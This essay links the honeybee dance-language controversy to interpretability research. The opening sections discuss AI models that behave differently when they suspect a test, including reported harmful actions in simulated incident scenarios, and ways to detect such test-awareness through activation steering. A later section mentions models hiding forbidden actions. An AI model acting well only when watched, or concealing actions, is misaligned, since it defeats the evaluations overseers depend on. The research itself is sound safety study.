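A model that suspects its values are being tested may behave better than it would in real use, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it believes no one will be harmed. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent rate may be too high. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, always after stating that the environment was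 simulated. The same two models scored 1 percent or less in AISI's exercises, so a low rate in one simulation evidently does not reliably predict the rate in another.

Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not. But some scenarios are both less realistic and less tempting, so suspicion would appear to improve behavior even if it had no effect. There may also be too few runs in which the model suspects nothing. The comparison also works only if models write down their suspicions, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

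### Changing the model's state instead of its prompt

Rewording the prompt does not solve this problem, because one change can have several effects. A sentence stressing that a person is real gives the model a fact, but it also draws attention to harm and may suggest that someone is checking how the model treats people. If the model then behaves well, any of these could be the reason. Telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced was meant to provoke self-preservation, but it also made an already contrived scenario more dramatic and perhaps easier to recognize as a test.

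Researchers can intervene inside the model without changing the prompt. They first look for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They then subtract it while the model works, much as others edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. The model should then behave worse if it was behaving well because it suspected a test, and about the same if it was behaving well because of its values.

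Activations can also contain information that a model's written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a report published with the model, says the model internally represented some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them. In the September assessment, Anthropic's analysis of activations suggested that Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic called this evidence weak. The evidence also does not show that the model uses the information, just as a probe's accuracy does not.

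Subtracting a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use may remove more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Tests of a model's values usually involve temptation and possible harm, so the direction may also represent "this could hurt someone", and removing it could make a model with good values behave badly. A large enough change can also push activations outside their normal range and disrupt the model's judgment in general. Researchers can check for general disruption by subtracting random directions of the same size. To check whether the model still recognizes harm, they can ask the altered model whether the action would hurt anyone, and see whether it still refuses harmful requests that look nothing like tests.

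If the model's behavior does not change, the intervention may have failed to remove its suspicion that it is being tested. Later layers might restore the suspicion, or the model might represent it in several places. As a positive control, researchers could train a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test, then check that subtracting the direction makes it misbehave. Without such a check, unchanged good behavior is only weak evidence of good values.

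## How research communities agree too early

Von Frisch shared the Nobel Prize in 1973. Gould's lamp experiment, which did more than any other to separate the dance-language explanation from the odor explanation, appeared in *Science* two years later. The Spectator (1975) reported it that December as news in an ongoing dispute.

According to *The Dancing Bees and the Discovery of the Honeybee Language*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by Tania Munz, biologists had generally accepted von Frisch's work for 20 years when Wenner challenged it in 1967. Wenner had withdrawn from active bee research by 1973, before the best answer to his objections appeared.

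The early agreement was right about the main question and had some good evidence behind it, such as von Frisch's flat-hive test. But people accepted more than the evidence supported. In his review of Wenner and Wells's 1990 book *Anatomy of a Controversy*, the psychologist Dominic Massaro lists the "facts" about bees that he and many colleagues had taught. The radar studies later contradicted one of these, that recruits can fly straight to the food after following a dance.

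### Reputation and training

Von Frisch had once been the outsider, a young researcher who disagreed with an established scientist, von Hess, over whether bees see color. Menzel and Daumer describe how von Frisch fed bees on a blue card among gray cards of many shades, then took away the food and put out fresh cards in a new arrangement. A color-blind bee would have confused the blue card with a gray one of the same brightness, but the bees landed only on blue. He ended the dispute in 1914 by performing the experiment at a zoologists' meeting.

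By 1967 the positions had reversed, and von Frisch was the famous scientist under attack. Wenner and Wells maintained that other scientists mostly ignored their results, suppressed their publications and denied them grants, as Douglas Allchin reports in a 1994 book review for the SHiPS Resource Center, a service for science teachers. Massaro, who sympathizes with them, repeats much of the complaint. This is the losing side's own account, and *Science* did publish the critics in 1967 and 1969, as did *Nature* in 1973, when Wells and Wenner wrote that the language hypothesis "fails as a predictive tool". But publication didn't ensure that other biologists would take their objections seriously or fund further tests.

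The two men had also learned to look for different things. Von Frisch trained in experimental physiology and studied what individual animals can do and how evolution might have favored those abilities. Wenner trained in mathematics, statistics and the behavioral tradition of the psychologist Theodore Schneirla. He thought about the whole hive in terms of probabilities and explained recruitment by simple conditioning. When recruits scattered over four feeding stations in 1967, Wenner saw the distribution expected from a random search, while von Frisch saw individual bees that wind and scent had led astray.

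These outlooks probably affected which explanation each man thought needed more proof. The two men were not simply divided over how clever bees are, since von Frisch himself wrote that a bee's brain "is not made for thinking". Researchers in new fields such as sociobiology and cognitive ethology also supported his explanation, and they had their own reasons to be interested in bee communication.

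### Why strong inference misled the critics

Wenner and Wells thought their opponents were only collecting support for a favorite idea, and they drew on two well-known essays about how to avoid this. In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended working with several hypotheses at once, so that a scientist would not become attached to one and see only the facts that fit it. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt described a procedure he called strong inference, in which scientists list the alternative hypotheses, run an experiment that will rule out at least one whatever the result, and repeat with those that remain.

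The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem raised two objections to such "crucial" experiments early in the twentieth century. First, an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the equipment and conditions. If the prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. Second, ruling out one explanation establishes another only if no others are possible, and scientists can't be sure they have thought of them all.

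Both objections apply to the bee dispute. Von Frisch used the first when he blamed Wenner's results on wind and on the way Wenner trained his foragers. The second explains how the critics could follow Platt's advice and still be wrong about the dance. Allchin points out that their method required exhaustive and mutually exclusive alternatives, and "dance" and "odor" were neither, because recruits can use both.

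Leaving out a possible explanation can greatly inflate confidence in another. Suppose the probability that recruits trained by Wenner's method ignore the direction in the dance is 0.05 if bees always follow the dance and 0.9 if they use only odor. Someone who starts with even odds between these hypotheses and observes this result ends up 95 percent confident in odor alone. A third hypothesis, that bees use either cue depending on the conditions, might also give the result a probability of 0.9. If all three start out equally likely, the same result leaves odor alone and the third hypothesis at 49 percent each.

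One of the critics' own experiments has this problem. According to Massaro, they noticed that recruits were reluctant to land at stations where no bees were feeding, and made those stations more attractive with visual and odor markers. Recruits then stopped preferring the station that the foragers were visiting. The odor explanation predicts this, but bees that use the dance to reach the area and then look for attractive signs could easily do the same.

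Massaro suggested that bees might rely on different cues at different times or combine them. Gould had reached a similar conclusion in 1975, but Wenner was still arguing for odor alone as a retired professor. UC Santa Barbara's *Bee Researcher Challenges Prevailing Theories* reports that he called the dance-language explanation "dogma".

Allchin also faults Wenner and Wells for exposing other scientists' commitments without examining their own, and for treating every revision of von Frisch's explanation as proof that it was wrong. Some revisions do protect a theory from evidence, but others lead to new predictions. For example, the two-stage account of recruitment implied that displaced recruits would fly to places with no food.

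The critics still improved the research. Allchin notes that later studies adopted many of Wenner's controls. The critics were also right that information in a behavior need not be a message. Massaro gives the example of a ladybird beetle walking at a fixed angle to the sun. If an experimenter turns the surface vertical, the beetle walks at the same angle to vertical, much as a dancing bee does, but nobody thinks the beetle is communicating with other beetles.

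### Unstated assumptions in interpretability

The conclusion of an interpretability experiment can also depend on an assumption that nobody has stated. Activation patching, for example, relies on the patch not activating a dormant pathway. Conditions like this are called identification assumptions because the causal claim follows from the data only if they hold.

Lin and Liu checked whether researchers state their identification assumptions in ten papers from four areas of the field, including the study of the name task in GPT-2 and the "illusion" paper by Makelov's team. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately explaining why it would identify the cause, and three others did this in part. Only the remaining two, both mainly critiques of existing methods, clearly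 separated a measure's result from the question of whether it identifies the cause.

In a second audit, two coders checked 30 papers and again found no such section. This result adds little because the coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as its title and venue. An abstract rarely reveals what sections a paper contains, so the count would probably have been zero in any field.

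Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the results don't show how common the problem is. In the larger sample, coders agreed 57 percent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26. They disagreed mostly about whether to count informal remarks on limitations. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a measure for an assumption.

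Lin and Liu think that the weak agreement strengthens their case, since clear statements would be easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague. They cite econometrics as a field where authors state their assumptions, but they did not code any econometrics papers by the same rules. Including some would have given the audit a positive control. The audit is reasonable evidence that several influential papers had no section dedicated to their assumptions, and weaker evidence that their authors ignored those assumptions.

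### Were the features basic units?

Much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders came from the hope that their dictionary, the set of features they use to rebuild activations, consisted of the model's own basic units. If so, researchers could treat each feature as a natural part in a mechanistic explanation. The field later had to revise the assumption that these features were basic units.

Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this hope in 2025. According to Lin and Liu, Leask's team trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. In another experiment, features from a larger autoencoder broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

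Lin and Liu treat the missing third as evidence that the dictionary does not recover the model's true units. By itself, it shows only that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, as a short list of chemical elements would be. The second result is stronger evidence, because a basic unit should not split into other units when researchers change the size of the dictionary. An explanation that names a particular feature may therefore depend partly on the dictionary size the experimenter chose.

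This doesn't make every result with features wrong. If changing a feature changes the model's output in a predictable way, that remains true whether or not the feature is basic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool". Researchers had to give up a claim about what the features are, but many uses of sparse autoencoders never depended on it.

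Some leading teams have since moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives priority to research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

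Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Developers also need to find out why models have attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These are reasons to change priorities, not evidence that any particular circuit explanation was false. The new work also needs tests of rival explanations, for example to decide whether a model attacked because it was confused or despite knowing better. When two influential teams change direction within a year or so, other researchers may follow before anyone has established how far complete explanations could have gone.

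### Naming the rival in advance

A simple remedy is to write down a rival explanation and what it predicts before running the experiment. Gould's test worked this way, since the position of the lamp determined where recruits should go if they used the dance. Von Frisch, however, offered his 1967 remarks about trees and wind after seeing the results.

Naming rival explanations is valuable but leaves much to do afterward, as an example from interpretability shows. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined why Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. On 129 questions with two options each, its accuracy fell from 100 percent to 48.1 percent. The researchers considered several explanations, including that the model comes to believe the wrong answer. They concluded that features for harm and refusal together stop certain attention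 heads from attending to the right option. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

Because they had listed rival explanations, the researchers looked for evidence against those that the answers alone could not exclude. A model might score 48.1 percent by guessing, or by reliably getting about half the questions right and the rest wrong. But the recovery to 93 percent is a weaker test of the attention mechanism than it may appear, because suppressing refusal might restore the right answers however refusal reaches the output. A good test is one for which the rival explanations predict different results.

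The support for this remedy comes from individual cases and the logic of evidence, not from comparing research groups that used it with groups that didn't. The remedy also can't protect researchers from an explanation they failed to imagine, though they can reduce that risk by including a possible outcome that none of their explanations predicts.

### Experiments by both sides

In 1967 some of von Frisch's colleagues offered to repeat the key experiments with Wenner, Johnson and neutral observers, and von Frisch hoped they would. Gould's own experiment, eight years later, changed the argument.

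Von Frisch had won over an opponent before by having him watch. Menzel and Daumer describe Otto Körner, the director of an ear clinic, who was so sure fish were deaf that he had an opera singer perform for a catfish. The fish took no notice. Von Frisch then trained a catfish by whistling before he fed it, seated Körner in front of the aquarium and whistled softly from a corner of the room. When the fish came out to look for food, Körner gave in.

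That case and the color-vision dispute were easier to settle than the one over the dance. A single fish that responds to a whistle refutes the claim that fish cannot hear. The dance dispute was about which cue recruits use and when, and one demonstration cannot answer that. Opponents would have had to agree on the training method, the stations and which bees to count, all of which they disputed. Both sides might have learned sooner that their methods produced different behavior if they had negotiated these points.

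There is a partial example in interpretability. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, joined Makelov's team as a coauthor of the 2024 conference version of its paper on illusions, and he also coauthored the reply that criticized the 2023 version. The two groups ended up agreeing on most of the data but not on what to call an illusion, though one case isn't enough to tell whether the shared author caused this.

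A researcher can get some of the same benefit alone by using the other side's method, which has worked better than any other remedy in the disputes covered here. Gould trained foragers as Wenner did and found that the effect of the dance almost vanished. Yin and Steinhardt measured in-context learning as Olsson's team had, and the ranking of the two kinds of attention head reversed in most of the larger models. In both cases, the two sides had been studying different things under one name. Neither side would have discovered this by repeating its own experiment. Wenner and Johnson had urged others in 1967 to repeat both their experiments and von Frisch's.

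### Controls and disclosure

A test may also be unable to give the answer researchers don't want, and positive controls can reveal this. The team that compared 75 copying circuits in Pythia models also ran its test on small networks with two known mechanisms, and the test distinguished the two. Running a test on a network where the explanation cannot be true is just as useful. When Wilson Wu's team did this with the interventions used to support the coset account, the results still favored the account. Both checks are good evidence about a particular test if the known case is about as hard as the unknown one.

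Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions and the evidence for each. For every core assumption, authors would report a test, report how the conclusions change if the assumption fails, or say what finding would count against it. For the name-task circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching does not activate parallel ones.

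This would take little effort and would give reviewers something specific to question. Nobody has yet shown that it prevents mistakes, and the comparison with econometrics is an argument by analogy. The bee dispute gives some reason to expect only modest benefits. In 1967 Wenner and Johnson published seven conditions for a fair experiment. The list clarified the disagreement and helped later experimenters, but von Frisch did not accept all of the conditions, and the dispute continued. Lin and Liu themselves recognize that such sections could become boilerplate.

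### Can AI agents test explanations?

If checking a rival explanation takes weeks, researchers may not do it. AI agents could make such checks much faster. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents explain circuits whose workings are known. They used 163 labeled components from 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program.

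In the HyVE system, a language model examines the activity of one component at a time, proposes what the component does, then writes and runs code for an intervention to test the idea. If the test refutes the idea, the model tries again, up to three times. The best model chose the correct label from five possible roles for 79 percent of components, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the most common label. The best score for describing whole tasks was 83 percent.

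The agents were better at proposing explanations than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that the explanations from the three strongest models were almost always based on their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its code ran without errors. 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran, but its tests were weaker. Newer models probably write more reliable code, so these figures may understate what agents can do now.

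Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any procedure. It ran a causal intervention in only 15, relied on observation in 12, and worked out the other 4 from the examples without loading the network. Yet it described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did. A correct description therefore doesn't show that the agent tested anything. On a network whose workings nobody knows, a user would have to read the record of the experiments to tell a tested explanation from a good guess.

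The difference became clear on a harder task, a ten-part arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been the best of the models at describing tasks in the small transformers, explained only one, mostly because it mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes.

Agents could also make early agreement worse. An agent that has read about a well-known circuit may repeat the published account, which would look like independent confirmation. Khan and colleagues left the name task out of their benchmark for this reason. HyVE also stops as soon as one explanation passes a test, which Chamberlin warned against. Researchers could instead require an agent to propose two explanations and run an experiment for which the two predict different results. Testing this on the 84 transformers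 would show whether it catches more of the agent's mistakes.
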